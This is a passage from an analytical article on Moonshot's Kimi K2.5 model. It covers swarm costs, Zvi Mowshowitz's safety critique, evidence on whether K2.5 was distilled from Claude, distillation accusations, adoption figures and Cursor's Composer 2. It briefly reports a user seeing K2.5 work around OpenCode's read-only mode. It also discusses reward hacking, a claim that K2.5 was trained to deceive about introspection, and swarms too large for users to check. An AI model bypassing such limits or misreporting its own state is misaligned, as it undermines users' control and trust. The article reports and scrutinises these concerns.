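and the swarm reads 12 million. Of these, 1.5 million are new and cost $0.90 at Moonshot's list price. If the server has cached the other 10.5 million, they cost $1.05, for a total of $1.95. A single agent that made the same 1,500 calls and cleared its history after every 200 would read about 146 million tokens and cost about $15. Output would add the same amount to both bills. Zozbot234 made the general point elsewhere in the thread, noting that subagents avoid the heavy cost of one very long session.

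Longer web pages would raise both figures, and a single agent that cleared its history more often would be at much less of a disadvantage. The saving also disappears if the swarm makes many more calls than a single agent would, which is quite possible when the limit applies only to critical steps. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* noted that Moonshot had not disclosed how much processing and memory the subagents used. Without the total number of tokens used for each score, buyers could not tell whether the extra 3.5 points on BrowseComp came at a low cost.

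## Zvi Mowshowitz's review and its safety criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reviewed K2.5 in February 2026. He still ranked it first among open-weight models, so he probably wrote the review before GLM-5 came out on 11 February. Besides judging K2.5's abilities, he asked what Moonshot had done to keep the model from causing serious harm, which rankings and coding trials do not measure.

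### How he judged the model

Mowshowitz combined published scores, social media posts and his own opinion, and did not describe any test of his own. The scores came mostly from Moonshot and Artificial Analysis, and he warned that benchmarks are useful but easy to overinterpret. His main contribution was to put the scores in context. He listed only four models with positive scores on the AA-Omniscience Index and put GPT-5.2 at −4, which makes K2.5's −11 look better than it does by itself. He wrote that most models answer too readily and score far below −11.

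Mowshowitz sorted much of the user feedback into positive and sceptical reactions and quoted five people from each group. He wrote that the first reactions he saw were unusually positive, so the even split reflects his selection rather than the balance of opinion.

A collection like this covers a wide range of uses, from web design to spreadsheets, and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Four of the ten people had also run their own tests on earlier models, so they could compare K2.5 with those. One of them, Kromem, asks new models the same series of questions, and K2.5 was the first to dispute a date concerning ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Kromem also noticed that good ideas in K2.5's reasoning did not always reach its final answer, which a test that grades only answers would miss.

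However, no two of the ten reported on the same task. When one praises a web page and another complains about mathematics, readers cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or tried different things. People who try a model in its first days also tend to be enthusiasts, and Mowshowitz could only choose from the posts he had seen.

A reader of *AI 157*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's weekly round-up, called his posts about models less than a week old the least valuable part of the blog. The reader argued that releases now came so quickly that each one mattered less than it used to. This objection applies less to the K2.5 review because Mowshowitz had delayed it a little. By then, he reported, the initial burst of activity had passed and many people had settled into using K2.5 as one of several models.

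### His verdict

Mowshowitz called K2.5 a "solid model", the leading open-weight one and excellent for its price, and he credited Moonshot with innovations in the agent swarm. He did not rate it as highly as Claude Opus 4.5, but recommended it to people who wanted to run the OpenClaw agent and could not or did not want to pay for Opus. He was more restrained than Eleanor Berger, whom he quoted as calling K2.5 a bigger event than DeepSeek's breakthrough a year earlier.

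Mowshowitz presented the advice about OpenClaw as the consensus, but only one of the posts he quoted, by Jiayuan Zhang, described using K2.5 with OpenClaw for any length of time, and Zhang had used it for one day. The advice was reasonable given K2.5's price and its good reputation for tool calling, but little direct evidence supported it.

Moonshot's product account had turned Zhang's praise into a slogan presenting K2.5 as a much cheaper rival to Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz replied that he always notes which competitor a company chooses for comparison. He recalled old car advertisements offering twice the mileage of a Civic and a smoother ride than a Taurus. An attentive viewer would learn from them that the Civic and the Taurus were good cars, and by the same logic Moonshot's slogan also advertised Opus.

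The slogan suggests that programmers regarded Opus as the model to beat, but it is weaker evidence that Opus was the best model overall. An advertiser needs a rival that buyers know and respect, and a claim about price works best against an expensive one. In Moonshot's own table, GPT-5.2 beat Opus on most of the headline tests, although Opus was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

Mowshowitz singled out K2.5's score on WeirdML, which was far behind those of the leading US models, as "very telling". He did not say why, but presumably he trusted the test because developers cannot easily prepare for it.

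K2.5's progress since K2 Thinking supports Mowshowitz's reading. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the Kimi Team reported 23.9% for K2 Thinking, 31.5% for K2.5 and 38.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.5 closed about half of the gap to Gemini. It also closed half of the gap on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On WeirdML, it closed only a ninth of the gap, gaining 3 of 27 points.

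WeirdML is a single test, so K2.5's bad result on it calls for caution. Mowshowitz made a similar point about good results in *On Kimi K3*, his later review of Moonshot's K3, where he complained that commentators repeatedly took one impressive benchmark result from a Chinese model as proof that America's lead was gone. But K2.5 also scored low on ARC-AGI-2, in results published in March.

### What Moonshot published about safety

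Under the heading "Safety Not Even Third", Mowshowitz wrote that Moonshot did not seem to have engaged meaningfully with AI safety and had said nothing about a strategy for catastrophic or existential risks, which are risks of very large-scale disasters, up to human extinction. He considered the danger to an individual user who turns everything over to AI agents a real but different problem.

The Kimi Team's technical report is consistent with his complaint. It covers the model's design, training and test results in detail but has no section on safety testing, misuse or catastrophic risk. During reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, the team used other models to grade K2.5's answers against what it calls Kimi's values. Its examples include helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, attractive output and strict instruction following. None of these would teach a model to refuse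 a harmful request, and strict instruction following could teach it to comply. The report gives these only as examples, though, so Moonshot may have graded other qualities too.

The Kimi Team did address reward hacking, which also concerns safety researchers. They graded answers by several sets of criteria so that K2.5 could not learn to exploit the quirks of any one set. But they presented this as a way to train a better model and did not discuss what might happen if a model learned to cheat anyway.

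The Kimi Team also tested K2.5 on computer use. The model saw screenshots and operated the mouse and keyboard, and its instructions included the computer's password. It completed 63.3% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The team did not report how often K2.5 did something nobody had asked for. That rate matters to anyone who gives an agent a password, especially since one user had seen K2.5 work around OpenCode's read-only mode.

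Mowshowitz had much more material when he reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 that February. In *AI 155*, he wrote that he had devoted two posts to Anthropic's extensive model card, a document about the model and its testing, before a third on benchmarks, reactions and capabilities. He covered K2.5 in a single post, with a few short paragraphs on safety.

Mowshowitz also called a result from Skylar DeTure, who ranks models on AI welfare, "a troubling sign". K2.5 came last of 104 models. It denied being able to introspect in 39 of 40 observations, compared with 21 of 40 for K2 Thinking and 3 of 40 for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. DeTure concluded that Moonshot had trained K2.5 to deceive people about its internal state.

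The difference from K2 Thinking is far too large to be chance, but it does not show deception, which would require that K2.5 can introspect in the relevant way and that Moonshot trained it to say otherwise. DeTure based the first claim on evidence about AI models in general and inferred the second from K2.5's answers. K2.5 could also have picked up the denials from its training data without anyone intending it. The result does show that the way Moonshot's models describe themselves changed considerably within three months.

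### Why the swarm worried him

Mowshowitz considered a possible defence of Moonshot: open models are safe in practice because people do not use them to their full extent, or, in his word, they are not "usemaxxed". He thought Moonshot had undermined this defence by making agent swarms a central feature. He expected an incident sooner or later. He had predicted that one would probably have happened at scale by then, and was pleasantly surprised that none had.

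The size of the swarm gives his worry some support. Moonshot advertised a maximum of 1,500 tool calls. Checking each one for ten seconds would take more than four hours, so users are unlikely to check them all. The orchestrator isn't a good substitute, because it sees only the subagents' final messages.

Moonshot's published examples mainly involved searching, reading and writing, where a mistake usually results in a bad report. The complete swarm also ran on Moonshot's own service, where the company could limit it or switch it off. Moonshot has no such control over downloaded copies, and other programmers can write software to run them as swarms with more dangerous tools. Mowshowitz's concern therefore applies more to what others might build with K2.5 than to the beta on Kimi.com. His prediction is hard to check because he did not say what sort of incident he expected.

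### Was the calm reassuring?

Mowshowitz ended his criticism by taking some comfort in the fact that there had been no incidents and nobody seemed worried about them, even though K2.5 had few safety protocols, if any. He took this to suggest that K2.5 was not capable enough to cause much concern. If it were, he wrote, "we would not dare be this chill about it all". He added that he at least hoped this was so.

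Calm is evidence of low capability only if a dangerous model would have caused alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

odds of danger after seeing calm = odds before × P(calm if dangerous) / P(calm if harmless)

Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that K2.5 is dangerous and thinks people would stay calm about a harmless model 95% of the time. If people would stay calm about a dangerous model only 30% of the time, their calm would lower the probability of danger to about 7%. If they pay so little attention that they would stay calm about a dangerous model 90% of the time, it would lower the probability only to about 19%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the argument depends on whether anyone was looking for danger.

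In his review, Mowshowitz sorted reactions from ten people who had tried K2.5 on tasks such as web design, coding, mathematics and document transcription. None of them described testing whether it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so their lack of alarm is weak evidence that it could not.

The missing safety protocols are also an odd reason for reassurance. A company may omit precautions because it tested its model and found them unnecessary, or because it never considered the question. Counting their absence in a model's favour regardless of the reason would make the most careless developers' models look safest. The technical report contains no results suggesting that the precautions were unnecessary.

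The lack of incidents is better evidence of safety than the lack of worry, but K2.5 had been out for less than five weeks. Even a model that caused one serious incident a year on average would have about a 92% chance of causing none in its first month, so the lack of incidents could easily have been luck. Someone could also misuse a downloaded copy without Moonshot ever knowing.

A stronger argument that K2.5 posed little danger is that it trailed the best US models on most tests, and those models were already in public use. This argument is still incomplete, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can block a user or withdraw a model, while Moonshot cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

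A model can also be behind in general but close to the frontier in one dangerous skill. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known security flaws in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. The Kimi Team reported 41.3% for K2.5, 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off, 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 slightly outscored Gemini, which had been far ahead of it on WeirdML, and scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek's open-weight model.

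The Kimi Team presented this result as a strength in "security-oriented software analysis". Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, but attackers can use the same skill. The test was easier than a real attack because the flaws were already known and the model received a hint. Even so, the score is better evidence about possible harm than the mood among users, and it is less reassuring, so Mowshowitz was right to call his conclusion a hope.

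### Readers' replies and Kimi.com's privacy terms

Neither of two readers who commented below the review addressed the safety argument. One wanted a powerful home computer to run many coding agents and their tests at once, which made a graphics card less important.

The other reader agreed that K2.5 was a good model but criticized Kimi.com's privacy policy, saying that Moonshot trained on users' prompts by default and offered no way to opt out. The reader also found it unclear whether the company's Singapore subsidiary or its Beijing headquarters was responsible, which affects whose laws protect the user.

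Moonshot's later terms address part of this complaint. Under the *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 4 August, the company still uses conversations to improve its models, after encrypting them and removing identifying details, but users can now opt out by asking customer service and verifying their identity. Kimi's *Data Usage and Sharing* explains that the opt-out covers old and new conversations but applies only to a whole account, so a user cannot exclude a single confidential file. The policy names Beijing Moonshot Technology and its affiliates as the operator and refers to China's Personal Information Protection Law. These documents are too recent to show whether the reader described the February terms correctly.

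Sharing a conversation can still be harmful after names are removed, because a business plan or unpublished program can be confidential without identifying anyone. Moonshot warns users to take care before uploading confidential material. People who ran K2.5 on their own hardware did not have to send their prompts to Moonshot, but those who wanted the complete agent swarm at launch had to use Kimi.com and accept its terms.

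## Whether K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs

Mowshowitz's review also collected reports that K2.5 sometimes said it was Claude when asked who it was. Several users concluded that Moonshot had distilled Claude, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Mowshowitz saw no shame in that, but noted that K2.5 needed to be told its own name and that even this did not work reliably.

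### The identity tests

A model often gets its name from the system prompt, the instructions a company or programmer places before the user's first message. In Kimi's published chat *Which Model Are You?*, K2.5 identified itself as Kimi K2.5 and gave its instructions as the source of that name.

A user called Enrico asked K2.5 "who are you?" without a system prompt, and it replied that it was an AI assistant named Claude. Another user, Moon, found that it might call itself Kimi, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, and that it then tended to stick to its first answer. That consistency means little, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any name it has already given.

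*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post written after 23 February 2026, reports the largest test. Its author used Claude to send 56 requests to each of 102 models, without a system prompt. Most of the requests asked in English or Chinese who the model was, and a few were simple greetings. K2.5 gave another model's name in 39% of cases. Only DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so more often, at 77%. K2.5 could introduce itself as Claude even in reply to a plain "hi".

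The 39% covers all wrong names, so the share for Claude alone may be lower. The author counted names with an automatic text search of the models' written reasoning and replies. Such a search can count "I am not Claude" as a claim to be Claude. Still, the examples in the post are unambiguous. In one, K2.5 reasoned that it should explain that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.

The author also asked K2.5 what it would think if told it was really Kimi. In one run it said it would be sceptical, though it had no "unshakeable proof" of being Claude. In another it said it would have to take the idea seriously, because it could not inspect its own weights.

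In *返回的内容为claude的思考过程的数据格式* (roughly, "The returned content is in the data format of Claude's thinking"), the Hugging Face user tzzhangyajun reported asking K2.5, running on another company's servers, to draw an elephant. At least 60% of the replies were in the format used to store Claude's reasoning and included the name of a Claude model. Software produces records in this format when it communicates with Claude, so the replies suggest that K2.5's training data contained logs of such communication. But programmers also publish logs and documentation in this format, and the user did not say how many requests the percentage was based on.

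Moonshot removed K2.5's default system prompt on 29 January 2026, two days after the release. In the changelog, reproduced in a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, the company wrote that the prompt "might cause confusion to users and unexpected behaviours". It did not mention Claude. If the old prompt named the model as Kimi, as the example code on the same page does, removing it would have made the Claude answers more common, so Moonshot is unlikely to have removed it to hide them.

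### Possible causes

If Moonshot deliberately collected Claude's answers for training, K2.5 should call itself Claude more often than it calls itself any other rival model, and it should resemble Claude most in the skills that Moonshot wanted to copy. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests that replacing the word "Claude" in the data would not be enough to stop K2.5 from identifying as Claude. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and threw out every answer that named a model or an AI company. Open models fine-tuned on the rest often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway.

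A more innocent explanation is that K2.5's web training data contained text from Claude. People post many chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on them learns that AI assistants tend to have one of a few well-known names. This would lead to a mixture of wrong names, as Moon saw with K2.5, and to the same mistake in models whose developers had no obvious reason to copy a rival. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question in Chinese and DeepSeek in reply to another. A commenter on the 102-model test added that some models trained on pre-2022 text and never taught a name claim to be Siri or Alexa.

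Moonshot may also have bought training data that a supplier had produced with Claude. K2.5 would then behave just as if Moonshot had collected Claude's outputs directly. Questioning the model therefore cannot show which happened, but purchase records or Anthropic's access logs could.

The Kimi Team fine-tuned K2.5 partly on answers from another Moonshot model, K2 Thinking. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Henk Poley wrote that K2 Thinking had seemingly been trained on outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. If he was right, K2.5 could have picked up some of Claude's manner indirectly.

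A model giving the wrong name is weak evidence for any of these causes, because its answer also depends on how thoroughly the developer taught it the right one. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study of Moonshot's later K3 and other models, points out that companies may also train their models not to claim to be ChatGPT, a well-known embarrassment for open-weight models. "Claude" would then be a more likely mistake, whatever the training data contained.

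In the same study, K3 identified itself as Claude in four of ten runs without a system prompt on 17 July 2026. Three days later it identified itself as Kimi in all ten, apparently because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Such a change can correct the name without altering the training data, so a correct name doesn't rule out distillation.

### DeTure's ranking

Skylar DeTure's welfare ranking also relies on what models write about themselves. K2.5 nearly always denied being able to introspect, and DeTure saw the denials as deception. But a model may have some access to its internal state and still lack the kind that a particular question is about. In the identity test, for instance, K2.5 said it could not inspect its own source code or weights, which is true of any model without tools for doing so. If DeTure's questions could be understood as being about that kind of access,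 some of the denials may have been accurate.

Because K2.5's weights are public, researchers could test whether it can introspect by artificially strengthening its internal representation of a concept while it runs and asking whether it notices anything unusual. If K2.5 regularly identified the concept but still denied being able to introspect, its denials would be false. Even then, the researchers would need evidence from its training to show that Moonshot intended the false denials. A developer might also train a model to make such denials because the developer mistakenly believes they are true, without intending to deceive.

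The ranking also does little to show whether K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs. Such training should make K2.5 describe itself more as Claude does, so it would be more useful to compare K2.5's rate of denial with Claude's on the same questions.

### Similarities in style

Some users thought K2.5's manner resembled Claude's. The user armistice was certain that Moonshot had trained it on Opus 4.5's outputs "in a not-very-tactful way" and considered its personality worse than the original K2's. Viemccoy also thought that Moonshot had included many of Opus's outputs in the training data, but called this a first impression and hoped it was wrong.

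Not everyone thought K2.5 resembled Claude. Eleanor Berger described its writing and personality as "Gemini-ish", and unleaded had compared it with ChatGPT or Gemini. Those who did see a resemblance to Claude may also have influenced one another. The user k said that K2.5 felt trained on Claude's outputs, but presented this as agreement with what others had written. In a fairer test, people would try to match unlabelled answers from several models to the models that produced them.

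Sam Paech, who runs EQ-Bench, compares models more systematically. He collects many texts from each model and identifies the words and short phrases it uses much more often than human writers do. A tree diagram then places models close together if they overuse the same expressions. According to Poley, this comparison put K2.5 near xAI's Grok and near GLM-4.7, which Poley considered to be derived from Gemini 3 Pro.

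Taken at face value, the result is evidence against K2.5 having absorbed Opus's style. But the comparison cannot show whether either model copied the other, since two models may also overuse the same phrases because both learned from a third or because their developers rewarded the same kind of prose. The comparison also uses creative writing, and a company that wanted Claude's programming skills would have had little reason to collect its stories. Moonshot could have trained K2.5 on millions of Claude's coding answers without making its fiction sound like Claude's.

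The study of K3 similarly found that the model sometimes claimed to be Claude but differed from it in style. In a set of test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3. K3's frequent use of dashes was closer to GPT-5.2's style. The author chose these expressions by hand, so the comparison is only exploratory, but it gives another reason not to infer a model's teacher from the name it gives.

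### The accusations against Moonshot

The strongest evidence that Moonshot used Claude comes from Anthropic, which can see who sends requests to its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories got around this through services that resell access.

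Anthropic said that Moonshot's requests came from hundreds of accounts and targeted reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision. It said Moonshot later tried to extract Claude's reasoning, and that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If so, the outputs were not stray text picked up from the web, and a supplier is less likely to have collected them alone.

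The volume would have been large enough to affect a model. The experiment with cleaned answers changed how models identified themselves with at most 1,000 examples, and 3.4 million is at least 3,400 times as many. K2.5 may be harder to change because it is very large, and Moonshot may have discarded many of the answers, but neither is likely to offset a difference of that size.

However, Anthropic did not name K2.5 or give dates for Moonshot's campaign. The campaign's targets fit K2.5 fairly well, since it added vision to K2's abilities and Moonshot tested it on operating a computer, but they would fit its successors just as well. Some of the exchanges may have taken place too late to be used in training K2.5, which came out less than four weeks before the accusation.

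Anthropic also had an interest in the matter, because it competes with Moonshot and supports US controls on chip exports. In the same statement, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, but Anthropic could use the downloaded weights to measure the probabilities K2.5 assigns to the answers Claude sent to the suspicious accounts. If these are much higher than the probabilities for similar answers that Claude never sent to anyone, Moonshot very likely trained K2.5, or a model it learned from, on the sent answers.

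Later accusations focused on other Kimi models. On 22 July 2026, the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy and believed the Chinese government probably knew about it.

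SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said Moonshot's distillation campaign had begun by mid-2025. They linked outputs from GPT-4o to K2 and outputs from Claude Fable 5 to K3, and listed other Claude, GPT and Gemini models that Moonshot had used. Moonshot developed K2.5 during this period, but SecureWorld's account does not link K2.5 to any of these models' outputs.

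The advisory is not fully independent of Anthropic's statement. Both describe MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the agencies cited industry reports of networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies' agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker confirmation than fully separate findings would be.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to the accusation about K3, denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

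Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Anthropic's complaint was that Moonshot had used false accounts and broken its terms of service, which the Chinese defence of the technique does not address.

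## What adoption and running costs showed

Usage is a useful check on what people posted about K2.5, because developers who keep sending work to a model have some reason to do so. Demand was high from the start. The coding-tool maker dax wrote that all the companies hosting K2.5 for the tool were overloaded and had asked dax to scale down. Mowshowitz, who quoted the post, concluded that K2.5 had exceeded expectations and that prices were too rigid to balance supply and demand. The shortage shows that hosts had underestimated demand, but dax did not say how much capacity they had set aside.

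The coding tool Kilo Code offered K2.5 free for a week after the release. Kilo's *What We Learned from a Week of Free Kimi K2.5*, from early February, reported usage of more than 50 billion tokens a day, three times the company's forecast. Within days, K2.5 also became one of the top models in the tool's mode for planning software, a rise that usually takes several weeks. But a free offer attracts people who would not pay and gives them no reason to limit their use. Some demand also went unmet, as one commenter tried K2.5 on three days of the offer and got nothing usable because of API errors.

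Evidence of K2.5's use with OpenClaw is mostly anecdotal. Jiayuan Zhang tested the two together for a day, and Mowshowitz quoted Alex Cheema, who said the K2.5 on his desk could run OpenClaw. Kilo later listed K2.5 at 72.1% on PinchBench, a test of OpenClaw tasks, which placed it 39th of 50 models. That list includes much newer models, so the ranking is weak evidence of how K2.5 compared in February.

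### Token counts on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. K2.5 rose and fell in the service's weekly rankings within two months.

| Week in 2026 | K2.5's tokens | K2.5's place |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early February | about 856 billion | 1st |
| To 24 February | 1.21 trillion | 2nd |
| To 28 February | over 600 billion | below 3rd |
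| To 23 March | – | below 9th |

The rows come, in order, from Aigazine, Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026), CGTN (2026) and Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (2026). Aigazine's article is undated, but its ranking does not mention MiniMax M2.5, which led both late-February rankings. The count for 28 February may cover an incomplete week, since MiniMax's total was also much lower than four days earlier. For all of February, KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* put K2.5 second with 4.02 trillion tokens, behind MiniMax M2.5 with 4.55 trillion.

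Free access probably explains part of the rise. At 50 billion tokens a day, Kilo's users would have used 350 billion in a week, about 40% of K2.5's total in the first row if the two weeks coincided. Free access to another model may also explain part of the fall. Kilo made MiniMax M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and another coding tool, Cline, ran a similar offer. Gülen reported that in the week to 24 February, MiniMax M2.5's usage nearly tripled and K2.5's fell by 20%.

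K2.5's 1.21 trillion tokens were a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic that week. However, TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of worldwide token volume at only 1% to 2% and noted that its users favour open models. K2.5's traffic on OpenRouter was therefore roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of worldwide token volume.

Token counts also overstate how much work agents do, because an agent resends its whole history with each new prompt, as the hosting company Cloudflare (2026) notes. In undated figures from OpenCode covering two months, the average K2.5 session used 1.9 million tokens, and 92% of the input was text the server had already cached. One such session counts as much in a token-based ranking as 1,900 chats of 1,000 tokens each.

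The same figures suggest that many OpenCode users paid less than Moonshot's list price. Users spent an average of $0.05 per million tokens. At list price, input alone would have averaged $0.14 per million, with 92% of it at $0.10 and the rest at $0.60. Output costs more than input. Some of the usage was probably free or discounted.

### Downloads

Mixpeek, a company that hosts AI models, lists K2.5 with 4.7 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but doesn't date the figure. That is about twelve times the 400,000 that KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reported for the original K2 in its first weeks. Few of the K2.5 downloads can have been complete copies, because at 595 GB each they would total 2.8 billion GB.

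*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so automated tests and bots raise the total. The count can therefore far exceed the number of users. For example, Hugging Face listed 172,096 downloads in one month for a version of K2.5 for Apple computers. If each had gone to a different person with two $10,000 Mac Studios, those people would have owned $3.4 billion worth of the machines.

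The download count can also be too low, because a company that downloads K2.5 once and serves it to a million customers may add only one to the total. The count is also skewed towards small models that run on ordinary computers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series had about as many downloads as Moonshot, OpenAI, Nvidia and three other developers combined. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compared the adoption of newer developers such as Moonshot to a rounding error. K2.5's early adoption was still strong for a model of its size.

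### Cursor's Composer 2

K2.5's best-known commercial use was in Composer 2, a programming model that the code-editor company Cursor released in March 2026. None of these counts would have revealed that use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement over earlier versions to the company's "first continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model on large amounts of text. It did not name the existing model.

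According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model's name in an outgoing request. The name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to K2.5 with added reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake.

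In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The statement did not mention the licence clause that requires large companies to display K2.5's name in their products. Cursor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, more than eight times the clause's threshold. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. But Moonshot can offer customers other terms, so a separate agreement could have replaced the requirement. Without knowing the partnership's terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke the licence.

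Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does name K2.5, describes the rest of the training. Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, extended this training to long texts, and fine-tuned the model on selected programming tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools customers' agents have. The model also learned to summarize its work when its context window filled up. Cursor rewarded a summary if the whole task succeeded, so the model learned which details it would need later.

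The table gives some of Cursor's results as percentages. Cursor ran the models in its own harness but took Claude's Terminal-Bench score from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 |

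CursorBench consists of private tasks from Cursor's engineers. Their requests are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests. K2.5 did worse on it than any other model Cursor listed, including the first Composer. It trailed Opus 4.5 by 12 points, while the gap on SWE-bench Verified was 4 points in Moonshot's table. This matches users' complaints that K2.5 struggled to change existing software. But Cursor built both the test and the harness, and a low score for K2.5 makes Cursor's own training look better.

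The harness clearly affected scores on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 scored less than a point above the 73.0% that Moonshot had reported for K2.5, but almost nine points above K2.5's score in Cursor's harness.

### What the choice says about K2.5

Cursor had money at stake and used about three times as much computing power to build on K2.5 as had gone into the base model, so it probably thought well of K2.5. But Cursor was choosing a starting point, and it deliberately ignored tests of finished coding agents because reinforcement learning can drastically change the skills they measure.

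Cursor compared K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, among others, on three measures. K2.5 answered 83.2% of questions about programming knowledge correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better than both at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's own code. Cursor chose K2.5 because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The choice is therefore good evidence that K2.5 had strong programming knowledge and was practical to train further, but not that it was the best open-weight model to use unchanged.

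There was also little competition from US developers. VentureBeat pointed out that Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, Google's Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with K2.5's 32 billion. VentureBeat thought this made OpenAI's model too "thin" for long coding tasks, but Cursor did not say in its report whether it had considered gpt-oss or why it did not choose it.

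Cursor used K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, even though newer open-weight models had come out. That suggests Cursor was satisfied with K2.5, though switching to another base model would have meant repeating much of the training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company has since begun training models from scratch.

### The effective cost

K2.5's low price was one of its main attractions, but a price per token is not the price of a finished job. For one task,

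cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Kilo found during its free week that caching worked as Moonshot had advertised, but that K2.5's long reasoning and answers diluted the savings. (Kilo illustrated this with a count of 140 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, which belongs to K2 Thinking. K2.5 used 89 million.)

Caching makes only the input cheaper, so verbosity accounts for a larger share of the bill when much of the input is cached. Suppose a coding session has 1.9 million input tokens, about OpenCode's average, and 50,000 output tokens. At Moonshot's prices, the output costs $0.15. Without caching, the input costs $1.14, and doubling the output raises the total bill by 12%. With 92% of the input cached, the input costs $0.27, and doubling the output raises the smaller bill by 36%.

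K2.5's verbosity also reduces its cost advantage over expensive models. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about eight times as much per token, but Artificial Analysis put the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index on Opus at "more than four times" that of K2.5. Kilo found the case for K2.5 less compelling for someone with an OpenAI or Anthropic subscription, since extra requests within the plan's limits cost nothing.

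Labonne thought that Moonshot's pricing was almost certainly unsustainable and that the company was spending investors' money to win users. Yet the cheapest of the eight hosts he listed for K2.5, DeepInfra, charged a blended price of $0.90 per million tokens. Moonshot's own prices averaged $1.20 at three input tokens per output token, a ratio commonly assumed in such figures. Hosts can also sell at a loss to attract customers, but they have less reason to do so with another company's model. Their prices suggest that Moonshot's were not far below the cost of running K2.5, though hosts do not have to recover the cost of training it.

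### Running K2.5 at home

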